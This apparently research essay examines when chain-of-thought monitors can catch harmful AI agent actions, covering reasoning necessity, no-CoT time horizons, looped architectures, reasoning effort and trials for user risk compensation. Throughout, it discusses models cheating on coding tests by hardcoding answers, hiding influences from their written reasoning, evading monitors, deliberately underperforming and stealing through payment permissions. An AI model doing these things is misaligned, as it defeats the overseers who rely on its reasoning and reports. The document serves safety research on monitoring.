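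Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested whether the reasons a model gives for its answers to medical questions affect those answers. They asked six models to name the clinical facts behind each answer, then removed those facts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. For one model, MiniMax, the share was 3.5% on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones.

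This result comes from only 23 hard questions, and Bolla and colleagues call it exploratory. Chance may account for some of it. The stated reasons appeared to matter more when a model's answer varied between identical runs, and such an answer can change after someone removes a fact even if the removal didn't cause the change.

Together, the experiments make it likely that a model's written reasoning and its answer are more closely connected on harder tasks. But the reasoning could still leave out something that influenced the answer, and Jia and Mu say their method can't test for that.

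### Influences that the text leaves out

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints about the answer into questions and checked whether models disclosed using them. They found less disclosure on harder questions. If hard tasks generally made reasoning transparent, they should have found more.

A likely explanation is that following a hint takes almost no reasoning, however hard the question is. Bürger and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could give the hinted answer without writing anything first. A harder question may also make the model more likely to use the hint, since it has less chance of finding the answer without it. If so, Chen and colleagues made the question harder, but the part they were monitoring, the use of the hint, stayed easy.

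Bürger and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning can leave things out even when the model needs it to reach the answer. They gave Qwen3-8B patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They counted written reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. Then they removed one fact at a time, such as the patient's sex, and had the model reason through the same case up to 2,000 times with the fact and up to 2,000 times without it.

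Suppose the model is right in 50% of attempts when the record includes the patient's sex and in 40.5% when it doesn't. The 9.5-point difference is 19% of the correct answers (9.5 ÷ 50), so sex must have influenced at least that share of them. The true share could be higher, because sex may also have affected answers that the model would have got right anyway.

These percentages are invented, but 19% is the average that Bürger and colleagues found for sex. For a record entry labeled "query on thyroxine", it was 24%. The model almost never gave either one as a reason. (The averages cover only cases in which removing the fact made a clear difference, so they don't apply to all patients.)

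Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels of necessity to explain how this can happen. Here the monitor must determine whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

- **Level 0.** The model can make the diagnosis without writing. Its text may be a justification that it produced afterward.
- **Level 1.** The model has to write to reach the diagnosis, but not to take age into account. It might need to convert the laboratory values into familiar units in writing, and then adjust for age in a single silent pass.
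- **Level 2.** The influence of age depends on the written reasoning. Age might slightly bias many of the steps, for example, without being the subject of any of them.
- **Level 3.** The model has to spend a number of consecutive passes mainly on age. Bürger and colleagues write this as level 3.m, where m is the number of passes.

The thyroid results are at least at level 1, because the model couldn't make those diagnoses without writing out its reasoning. A further test suggests that they reach level 2. Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, stopped it once the model had settled on a diagnosis, and then added the sex to the record while keeping the reasoning fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect of sex, and the figure for the thyroxine entry was 14%. Most of the influence must have come through the reasoning the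 model needed to write, yet the model hardly ever acknowledged that influence in its reasoning.

Normal laboratory values can differ between men and women, and the model may simply have applied the appropriate range without saying so, as a doctor might. It would matter very little if a monitor missed this. But it would be a serious problem if an agent screening job applicants used their sex without saying so.

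Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become readable at level 3 when m is large enough. They think an earlier experiment by Scott Emmons and colleagues, in which monitoring was close to perfect, was probably at this level. They did not test level 3 themselves. All their examples involve harmless behavior in models with at most 31 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. Nobody knows how large m has to be, so developers can't yet use the levels to decide which dangerous acts a monitor would catch.

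### Hard tasks with easy harmful parts

A hard task can have easy parts. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model that cheats on a difficult programming assignment. The model may need a lot of written reasoning to understand the assignment and realize it can't complete it honestly. But the cheating itself can be trivial, such as making the program return the answers the tests check for. A monitor would then have pages of reasoning about the programming to read, but possibly nothing about the decision to cheat.

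If the cheating needs a complicated plan of its own, the model has to work out that plan somewhere, and a monitor has a much better chance of seeing it. Protection against a particular harmful act therefore depends much more on whether the act itself needs long reasoning than on how hard the assigned task is.

Conversely, fixing one line of code needs no written reasoning, but an agent asked to do it might begin an elaborate theft of data that would need planning. A monitor could therefore provide more protection on easy tasks than the 20% in the invented example suggests.

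Tasks and harmful acts can need different amounts of reasoning, which affects what a shift in workload can achieve. Suppose a monitor catches 20% of harmful acts that need little reasoning and 90% of those that need a lot. If an agent attempts eight of the first kind and two of the second in 1,000 tasks, the monitor catches 3.4 of the ten on average, or 34%.

Suppose users now move a fifth of their work from easy tasks to hard ones, as in the earlier example. Coverage measured by task rises from 46% to 60%, but if the agent still attempts eight short harmful acts and two long ones, the monitor still catches 34% of them. If the harder work gives the agent two more opportunities for long harmful acts and it takes both, the monitor catches 5.2 out of 12, or 43%, but the number that get through rises slightly, from 6.6 to 6.8.

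The earlier offset ratio of about −30% has the same weakness because it was also measured by task. If every harmful act were short, the monitor would catch 20% of them both before and after the move, and the ratio would be zero.

OpenAI draws a related distinction in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. It found that the model could evade its monitors when instructed to in tests, but suggests that the risk "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". This is consistent with the argument from necessity. However, OpenAI bases the suggestion mainly on not having seen one particular kind of concealment, which is weak evidence for a general limit. Such a limit would also be less reassuring if many of the harmful acts that matter needed little reasoning.

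Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes that developers find out which harmful acts require written reasoning by repeating their existing tests of dangerous abilities without letting the model write out its reasoning. If the model fails a test that it passes with written reasoning, anyone monitoring for that act should have reasoning to read. If it still passes, the developer needs a different protection against that act.

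A test of whether a model can do a task without written reasoning can be wrong in either direction. The model may work through the problem in its final answer, which makes it look more capable without written reasoning than it is. Or the researchers may fail to bring out everything the model can do silently, which makes the task look harder than it is. The second mistake is more dangerous, because the developer would then rely on a monitor that has no written reasoning to read. Even when a model does need to write out its reasoning, someone still has to show that a monitor can understand it.

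Users can also change how much reasoning a harmful act requires. Korbak and colleagues expect that fewer dangerous acts will require reasoning as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. For example, an agent that can only draft payments would have to plan how to get around several controls to steal money, but an agent with permission to pay invoices could do it in one step.

Suppose a company gives its agents that permission because it trusts its chain-of-thought monitor. This would be risk compensation, but the workload data might not show it. If the agents were doing harder tasks than before, coverage measured by task would rise even as the monitor became less likely to catch a theft.

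## How stronger models and user settings change relative difficulty

A task can stop needing written reasoning even if users keep asking for the same things. Suppose a company has its agent reconcile the same kind of accounts every month. Last year's model had to work through them in writing, but this year's gets most of them right without writing anything. The accounts are still as hard for a person, but their relative difficulty has fallen, and a monitor may find less in the text. A log of tasks would show no change. If d in the coverage formula stands for how long a task takes a person, the shares w(d) stay the same while the success rates s(d) fall.

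### The time horizon without written reasoning

A model's no-CoT time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time without writing any reasoning, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The measure adapts a method from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that length. The time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

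In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt applied this method to mathematics problems that models had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every nine months.

In Greenblatt's earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, each prompt contained ten solved examples and told the model to give only the number, to keep it from reasoning in writing. Models did better if the prompt repeated the problem several times or added filler, such as counting, before the answer. Repeats let a model do more computation in parallel but add almost no sequential steps. Such an odd prompt might also cue the model to be careful, so the measured horizon could depend partly on the wording.

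The human times are the weakest part of the estimate. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5, with reasoning turned on, how long a typical entrant in an American mathematics competition would need for each problem, and did not time anyone. If all the model's estimates were double the true times, the true horizon would be 1.75 minutes, but the doubling time would still be nine months. If it overestimated only the long problems, the doubling time would be wrong too. Competition problems also differ from most work that people give to agents, because everything the model needs is in the question.

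A 50% success rate may be the wrong threshold for safety. A simple curve of METR's kind puts the chance of success without writing at

h ÷ (h + t)

where h is the horizon and t is the time a person would take. On this curve, a model with a 3.5-minute horizon would still solve one in ten problems that take a person 31.5 minutes. A harmful act that an agent can pull off silently one time in ten is still a serious problem for a monitor.

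### Nine months and 3.6 months

With reasoning allowed, time horizons are growing much faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study. If both trends applied to the same tasks, the ratio of the horizon with reasoning to the horizon without it would double every six months (1/3.6 − 1/9 = 1/6). Models would then depend on writing out their reasoning for a widening range of work, which would help monitoring.

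But the two numbers come from different tasks. METR used mostly software tasks, on which an agent can run code, look at the result and try again. Greenblatt gave models mathematics problems, with one attempt and no tools. His trend also ends in 2025, while METR's includes models from 2026.

Doubling a time horizon isn't equally hard at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AIs on 228 software tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were barely harder for the AIs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Opus 4.5's no-CoT horizon of 3.5 minutes is near the start of that range. Difficulty may not level off in the same way for mathematics without written reasoning, but if it does,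 a modest improvement could take the no-CoT horizon to half an hour well ahead of the nine-month schedule.

The horizon with reasoning can also rise even if silent ability barely changes. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output. A model that learned to use its written notes better would raise METR's number but not Greenblatt's.

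### When the workload stays the same

Suppose the median task in a company's workload takes a person 14 minutes. If a model's horizon is 3.5 minutes and doubles every nine months, it would reach 14 minutes in 18 months. The model could then do half of the 14-minute tasks without writing anything.

The table shows this for an invented workload in which 30% of tasks take 3.5 minutes, 40% take 14 minutes and 30% take 56 minutes. Its percentages, calculated from the curve above, are the share of tasks that the model would fail if it couldn't write out its reasoning.

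| | Horizon | Short tasks | Median tasks | Long tasks | Whole workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.5 min | 50% | 80% | 94% | 75% |
| 18 months later, same tasks | 14 min | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 18 months later, tasks four times as long | 14 min | 50% | 80% | 94% | 75% |

With the same tasks, the share falls by a third, though users have done nothing. In the last row, task length has also doubled every nine months, so every task is as long relative to the horizon as it was at the start. The share of tasks above the horizon stays constant too. (None of these percentages is the monitor's coverage, since the text can leave things out when the model needs it and can be revealing when the model doesn't.)

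Real users may be somewhere in between. The average value of Claude Code sessions rose by 27% in seven months. If task length grew at the same rate, it would double about every 20 months, and tasks would be 1.85 times as long after 18 months. About 62% of the invented workload would then need written reasoning, so longer tasks would offset roughly half of the decline. But sessions may have become more valuable without containing longer chains of reasoning.

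On Claude.ai, by contrast, tasks seem to have become simpler. Anthropic estimated that the time a person would need to do the average task alone fell by about two minutes between November 2025 and February 2026. Newcomers brought simpler questions and the models improved, and both changes would have lowered relative difficulty there.

The nine-month doubling time may already be out of date. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that models with lower perplexity before their later training could do more without written reasoning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover argues that this link is reliable and asks every leading developer to publish it for its own models. The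 perplexity of OpenAI's models has recently been falling faster than its earlier trend, so their no-CoT horizons have probably been growing faster too.

Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written satirical summary of draganover's post, gives the post's estimate of an internal OpenAI model's horizon as 25 minutes, with a margin of error from 15 to 50. This is a poor source for an important number, but if the estimate is right and comparable with Greenblatt's, the horizon passed the 14-minute median in about a year instead of 18 months. Only 39% of the invented workload would then still need written reasoning.

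### More computation between readable steps

Opaque serial depth sets a ceiling on how much a model can compute between readable steps. Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, give a rough formula for a standard Transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ context + 17)

Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token inside a layer, and context is how many tokens it is working with. Both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues count operations slightly differently, so this can't be compared directly with their figure for Gemma.)

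The next table shows what various changes would do to this invented model.

| Change | Depth |
|---|---|
| None | 5,160 |
| Twice the context | 5,220 |
| Each pass through the layers repeated once | 10,320 |
| 1,000 reasoning steps without text | 5,160,000 |

The third row is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once before it writes a token. The last row is a model that feeds its internal state back into its first layer instead of writing a token and reading it back. Meta's experimental COCONUT model works this way. Each time the model does this, it adds another full pass to the chain, whereas a model that reasons in text starts a new chain with every token.

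A model that uses 60 layers twice is about as deep as one that uses 120 layers once, so looping isn't dangerous in itself. The worry is that a developer could easily add more loops. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Open models have deepened so slowly that even doubling their depth would be like years of ordinary scaling.

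The no-CoT horizon can rise even if a model's depth puts a low ceiling on it. Developers can train a model to do several written steps in a single forward pass, so that it can do more without writing out its reasoning, at the same depth. If Anthropic's models have grown deeper as slowly as open ones, most of the growth in the horizon that Greenblatt measured came from using the available depth better.

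Low depth doesn't guarantee readable text either. By Redwood Research's definition, words count as a readable step if the model first learned them from human writing, even if later training has turned its reasoning into gibberish. The definition is this generous so that a developer can calculate depth from the design before training, when it can still choose a different design. It can measure monitorability only after training.

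GPT-6 Astra may be the first major release to which this applies. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report in The Information that OpenAI gave Astra a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Greenblatt said that, if the report is true, the new architecture "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". According to draganover, it is reportedly a looped transformer.

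The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra is significantly less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. So the decline isn't just because Astra writes less. A customer who moved from Sol to Astra would probably lose some protection even if Astra wrote the same amount for the same tasks. Greater depth could explain this, but so could Korbak's explanation that Astra is simply more intelligent.

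A stronger model could still be safer overall if it misbehaved less often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. To the extent that the flags depended on reading Astra's reasoning, some of that drop could reflect misbehavior the monitor missed.

### Reasoning effort

Users can't choose a model's depth, but they can often choose how much reasoning it writes before it answers, through a setting called reasoning effort. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) tested how this setting affects a monitor.

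The researchers needed cases in which they knew what the model had done. In some tests, they changed one thing in the prompt, such as telling the model that nobody would deploy it if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity, and checked whether the monitor could detect the effect of that change. In others, they gave the model a programming task that was impossible to complete honestly, so if it passed the task's checks, it must have cheated.

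Each monitor's score was the share of such cases it caught multiplied by the share of innocent cases it cleared. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 95% scores 0.76, and random guessing scores 0.25. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Scores were generally quite low when reasoning was short or when the monitor saw only actions. Guan and colleagues conclude that increasing reasoning effort is a practical way to improve monitoring, because effort is "currently a deployment choice".

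But raising the effort setting doesn't make a task harder for the model. The model writes more because it is inclined to, not because the task requires it, so higher effort protects less against a model that is trying to hide something than these scores might suggest.

A developer can also get more text to monitor by asking the model a follow-up question after it finishes a task, such as whether it did anything "sketchy". The developer pays for this extra text only when a case looks suspicious. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that follow-up questions helped the monitor most when the model had worked at low reasoning effort. The monitor gained more from the reasoning the model wrote before its reply than from the reply itself. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

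### The monitorability tax

Choosing a smaller model makes the same task relatively harder. A smaller model does less computation for each token it writes, so it has less opportunity to reason internally and has to write more to reach the same result.

OpenAI tested whether this helps a monitor by training a series of models, the largest with about 100 times the initial training compute of the smallest. It gave them the same further training in mathematics, science and programming. It then ran each model at several levels of effort and compared models that performed equally well. In general, a smaller model at high effort could match a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor.

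OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra spending and the lost performance that can result from replacing a large model at low effort with a small model at high effort. In an invented example, the large model solves 70% of problems for one cent each, and the small model solves 70% for three cents each. A company that switches to the small model pays two cents more per problem for the same results. If it had spent three cents per problem on the large model instead, it might have solved 74%, so the switch lowers performance by four percentage points at equal spending. OpenAI describes the actual loss of performance as small.

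The evidence for the tax is fairly thin. OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance could explain why the medium-sized one was noticeably out of line with the others. The tests of ability resembled the training tasks, so the small models might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also left out waiting time, which matters a great deal to a programmer watching an agent.

The swap also works only if a smaller model can do the job. For the hardest work, a company may already be running the largest model at the highest effort, in which case no smaller model could match it. Written reasoning is most necessary for these tasks, so the tax is most useful for moderately difficult work that a large model could do with almost no written reasoning.

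Most users have little reason to pay the tax, because they would spend more money and wait longer while much of the benefit would go to the developer and to anyone the agent might harm. A user who lowers the effort setting is probably in a hurry or close to a usage limit, so coverage would fall without any risk compensation. It would be risk compensation if a developer lowered the default effort because it trusted its monitor.

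### Defaults, routers and the choice of model

Defaults can affect how much reasoning people use far more than individual choices do. In August 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a router, which decides whether a request goes to a fast model or one that reasons first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said soon afterward that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. In December, OpenAI removed the router for free users, who then got the fast model unless they asked for reasoning.

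So most people who got written reasoning after the change had not been choosing it before. These figures are shares of people, not requests, and come from a chat product, where less can go wrong than with an agent acting by itself. A router also saves reasoning for requests that seem to need it. That keeps costs down, but an agent could then do something harmful during a task that looks easy and leave a monitor almost nothing to read.

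Users also choose between models, and they tend to pick stronger ones for harder work. Of Anthropic's three classes of model, Opus is the most capable, and Sonnet was the default in the chat product. In February 2026, paying Claude.ai users chose Opus for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. On Claude.ai, the share using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points for every additional $10 in the hourly wage of people who do the task for a living. The share rose by 2.8 points among businesses that build Claude into their own software, perhaps because a program can switch models automatically.

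Users' habit of sending harder tasks to stronger models keeps relative difficulty down. The effect could be large for one person who switches to Opus for a hard job, but it is probably small across all users. Suppose Opus has twice the no-CoT horizon of the other models. The ten-point difference in Opus use between computing and educational tasks would then make the typical horizon about 7% longer for computing (2^0.1 = 1.07). At one doubling every nine months, better models lengthen the horizon by that much in about four weeks.

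Choosing Opus may also give a monitor more to read. Anthropic notes that the Opus class uses the most tokens, so a user who picks it for a hard task could get a model that writes more than a weaker one would, even though it needs to write less.

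## How to detect offsetting behavior in AI use

A new model can change how well a safeguard works at the same time as users change what they ask for, and a developer who tracks only total coverage may notice neither change. In the invented example, suppose a new model lowers the success rates of readable reasoning from 20%, 60% and 90% on easy, medium and hard tasks to 10%, 40% and 85%. Suppose users also move a fifth of their work from easy tasks to hard ones again. Coverage rises from 46% to 49%, which looks like a small improvement.

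| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old workload | 46% | 34% |
| New workload | 60% | 49% |

With the old workload, the new model would have reduced coverage by 12 points, to 34%. The move to harder work then added 15 points. If the workload changes first, it adds 14 points and the model change removes 11. The move adds slightly more with the new model because its success rates on easy and hard tasks are 75 points apart instead of 70. Neither order is more correct, so it is reasonable to average them, which gives 11.5 points lost from the model change and 14.5 gained from the workload change. Demographers often split changes this way with Kitagawa's method, which *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) compares with a similar method from economics.

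To detect offsetting behavior, a developer has to sort tasks by how hard they are for a person. If the developer sorted them by difficulty relative to the model's ability, some tasks would move from hard to medium just because the new model was better, and that improvement would look like a change in what users wanted.

The split also doesn't explain why users moved. A comparison with similar users who don't have the safeguard could help, but such users are hard to find. Suppose they moved only three quarters as far, to 35% easy, 30% medium and 35% hard tasks. With that workload, the new model's coverage would be 45.25%. Drift unrelated to the safeguard would then account for 11.25 of the 15 points, and the response to the safeguard for 3.75.

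### A two-by-two trial

A developer could create the comparison by randomly assigning users to four groups, two with the safeguard and two without. In each pair, the developer tells one group that the safeguard is on and tells the other nothing. The table gives invented numbers of serious incidents per million sessions.

| | Told nothing | Told that the safeguard is on |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard off | 100 | 120 |
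| Safeguard on | 60 | 72 |

Users in the same row have the same protection and differ only in what they have heard, so comparing the two columns within a row isolates the response to the safeguard. Here, the message leads users to take 20% more risk. Comparing the two rows among users who heard nothing gives the gain with behavior held fixed, 40 incidents. People usually know about a safeguard they have, so the actual gain in ordinary use is the fall from 100 to 72, or 28. The offset ratio is 30% (1 − 28/40). Because both gains come from the trial, an engineer's overoptimistic forecast can't be mistaken for compensation.

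Drift affects all four groups, because a new model or a tax deadline comes at the same time for everyone. Among users with no safeguard and no message, any change over time is due to drift alone. Among users who have the safeguard and know about it, a before-and-after comparison mixes drift with compensation.

Counting incidents per session would miss people who respond by using the agent more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a setting in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Business users who adopted it submitted about 25% more code changes, though they had chosen to adopt it and may have been busier anyway. If informed users in the example ran 25% more sessions, the same number of people would have 90 incidents instead of 72, and the offset ratio would be 75%. So the trial should count incidents per user. (Even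 that may be too harsh on the safeguard, since some of the extra sessions would replace work that people used to do by hand, with mistakes of their own.)

The full design suits only safeguards that users can't see, such as a chain-of-thought monitor that seldom blocks anything. Users will notice step-by-step approval, so a developer could instead randomize who has it and treat the other group's tasks as the workload people would have chosen without it. Applying approval's initial success rates to that workload gives the expected coverage, which the developer can compare with the coverage users actually get.

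Saying nothing about protection may not keep behavior perfectly fixed either, since people in Gamble and Walker's helmet experiment took more risks even though nobody had mentioned it. More reassuringly, the review *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* cites crash data in which adjusting for possible risk compensation made almost no difference.

### Avoiding the lie

Telling study participants they have a safeguard when they don't puts them in danger. In the example, the false message causes 20 extra incidents per million sessions. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, discuss a similar medical design, in which researchers lie to two of the four groups about whether they are getting a drug. They propose "authorized deception", in which people learn before joining that the study will mislead some participants, and researchers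 explain the details afterward. This could work for an exercise in a test environment. With real work, I expect the warning would make people more careful, which would distort the result.

The offset ratio needs only the 100, the 60 and the 72, not the group that hears the lie. A staggered rollout can supply all three numbers without telling anyone anything false. The developer would turn on the monitor for randomly chosen users without announcing it, tell them about it a few months later, and leave other users without it until the study ends. Some people would still object to a company keeping quiet about a monitor, so the developer should at least tell everyone beforehand that protections vary between users.

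In medicine, a *stepped wedge* trial gives everyone the treatment eventually, in random order. More people have the treatment at later dates, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the treatment. *Design, rationale and analysis plan for the Stand Up for Health trial* therefore calls time a confounder "by design". When a safeguard is rolled out this way, analysts have to allow for time by comparing people who have it with people who, on the same date, are still waiting for it.

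The order in which groups start also has to be random. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015) point out in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* that randomizing prevents anyone from biasing who goes first. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans from August 14, 2026, but left it optional at first for large companies. Comparing those groups would mix the effect of auto mode with every other difference between, say, a freelancer and a bank. Random start dates within each plan would have given much better evidence with little extra work.

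Another honest approach is to vary participants' chance of treatment. Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects*, propose truthfully telling some participants that their chance is high and others that it is low. Treatment is then assigned at random within each group. In six existing antidepressant trials, people dropped out less often when their chance of getting the drug was 65 to 70% than when it was 50%, so even a modest difference may change behavior. The trials differed in other ways too, and Chassang and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

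For an AI monitor, the stated chances might be 80% and 20%. If people respond in proportion to the chance they hear, the groups would differ by 60% of the full response. Detecting that difference would take about 2.8 times as many users as detecting the full response (1 ÷ 0.6²).

### Measuring success rates

To measure a safeguard's success rates separately from the workload, a developer can keep a fixed panel of tasks and rerun it on every new model. The main problem is that the tasks become too easy as models improve. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98% on ten of its benchmarks. Its baseline estimate of the horizon was 7.2 hours, with an error range from 13 minutes to no upper limit. The developer therefore has to add harder tasks while the old ones are still informative, and run both sets on at least one model to link the results.

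The panel can include tests of how accurately models answer without written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured this on 43 benchmarks. Guessing makes some questions unusable, because a model that chooses randomly among four options is right 25% of the time, far above the 1% cutoff that Bürger and colleagues used to classify reasoning as necessary. These tests are also hard to apply to an agent's work, which may involve running code and reacting to the result.

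OpenAI's monitorability tests measure more directly what a monitor can detect. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Some of the tests run each question 30 times with a change to the prompt, such as a hint, and 30 times without it. If the hint has no effect, chance will still make it look effective on roughly half the questions. The score then counts the monitor as missing an influence that wasn't there.

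A test of whether a model deliberately underperforms had already misled OpenAI once. Monitorability seemed to fall late in training because the model had mostly stopped underperforming, which left the monitor little to detect. The released code uses 18 of the 30 runs to decide whether a question counts and the other 12 to score it. OpenAI reports no score if fewer than 10% of questions show a positive effect.

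But this filter can keep different questions for different models, which makes comparisons less reliable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the same method to compare Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size, and found that they matched on some of the tests. The two models may have been scored on slightly different questions. To track one product over time, a developer could also report results on the questions that the filter keeps for both the old and new models.

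Bürger and colleagues also point out that OpenAI didn't measure whether the models needed their written reasoning, so a good score may reflect a tendency to write reasoning out instead of a need to. They add that a hint can influence a response that ends in some other answer, so a monitor may get credit for finding no influence when there was some. The coding tasks are supposed to be impossible without cheating, but if a model finds an honest solution, the test counts it as cheating, and a monitor that correctly flags nothing loses points.

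*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes fewer resources, in which an AI system grades whether a model's reasoning is understandable and complete. Five models scored between 95% and nearly 100%. The method covers only hard problems that the model solved, so it can't measure the success rate on easy tasks.

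The most direct test of human approval is to plant a dangerous request and measure how many people refuse it. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment without telling them which behavior it was studying. Partway through, one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. If 13.6% is typical, the 65 to 90% in the invented example is far too high. People may refuse more often in real work, since the testers had no project of their own to lose.

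### Measuring the workload

Models usually assign the difficulty labels because nobody can read millions of sessions. Anthropic uses Claude for this and, for privacy reasons, can't inspect the underlying data by hand. A change of labeling model can then look like a change in the workload. Suppose 40% of tasks are hard and a newer model labels a tenth of those medium. Hard tasks then appear to fall from 40% to 36% of the workload. If the original success rates for hard and medium tasks differ by 30 points, the estimated coverage of readable reasoning falls by 1.2 points (4% × 30 points), even though the workload hasn't changed.

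The developer can catch this by having both labelers sort the same sample and by timing people on some of the tasks. The labeler should also see only the user's request. If it sees the whole session, it may label a task hard because the agent struggled, and the label will depend on which agent did the work.

Following the same users over time prevents newcomers from changing the average, but it requires many sessions per person. Anthropic's study of expertise in Claude Code averaged only 1.7 sessions per person, which is too few to see anyone's habits change. Cautious users may still drop out, and a panel of established users excludes newcomers, so the developer should recruit a new group every month and report each group separately. It should also follow people across products, to catch moves like the one from Claude.ai to Claude Code.

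### Slow responses and missing tasks

Compensation takes time, because people have to learn what a safeguard does for them. The Volvo drivers' distraction rose mostly in the second half of their month. If half of the eventual response to an AI safeguard appears within six weeks, a four-week trial would detect 37% of it and a 12-week trial 75%. Attention can also fade within hours. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

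A trial can also understate how much users respond to a safeguard if the same person works with it for a month and then without it, because bold habits from the first month may carry over. It is safer to keep each user in one group, or to move users only from having no safeguard to having one, as a staggered rollout does.

People may also keep some tasks out of a study. METR (2026) had this problem when it repeated its trial of how AI tools affect programmers' speed. Developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the original trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the new trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI among returning developers and 4% less among new recruits, but both margins of error included no change.

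METR considers the new results unreliable, mainly because people avoided working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others declined to take part, though METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged them.

A trial that randomly turned a safeguard, such as a monitor, on or off for each task would have the same problem. Someone who would let an agent reorganize a customer database only with the monitor on wouldn't submit that job if the monitor might be off. The trial would therefore miss the work that people take on because they feel protected.

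Giving everyone the same tasks would solve this when measuring how closely people check. But it would stop people from choosing harder work, which is one of the responses the trial should measure. To measure that response, the developer has to randomize by user. METR warns that this makes people more likely to refuse to join and the trial less likely to detect an effect. Refusals are less of a problem for a developer who randomizes a default setting in its own product, because users don't have to volunteer.

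### Why serious incidents are too rare to count

Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rare events, the number of sessions needed in each group is about

7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of an incident per session. In the two-by-two example, users with the safeguard had 60 incidents per million sessions if they heard nothing and 72 if they knew about it. Detecting that difference takes about 7.2 million sessions in each group. A large developer may have that many, but it would also have to find roughly 950 serious incidents and judge them consistently.

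Suppose the developer instead measures the share of sessions spent on hard tasks, and the message raises it from 20% to 24%. This is also a 20% relative increase, but detecting it takes only about 1,700 sessions per group (with a small adjustment to the formula for common events). In practice, both sample sizes should be larger, because sessions by the same person tend to be alike.

A small trial with no incidents also offers little reassurance. If 10,000 sessions pass without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 300 per million, which is three times the example's rate without any safeguard.

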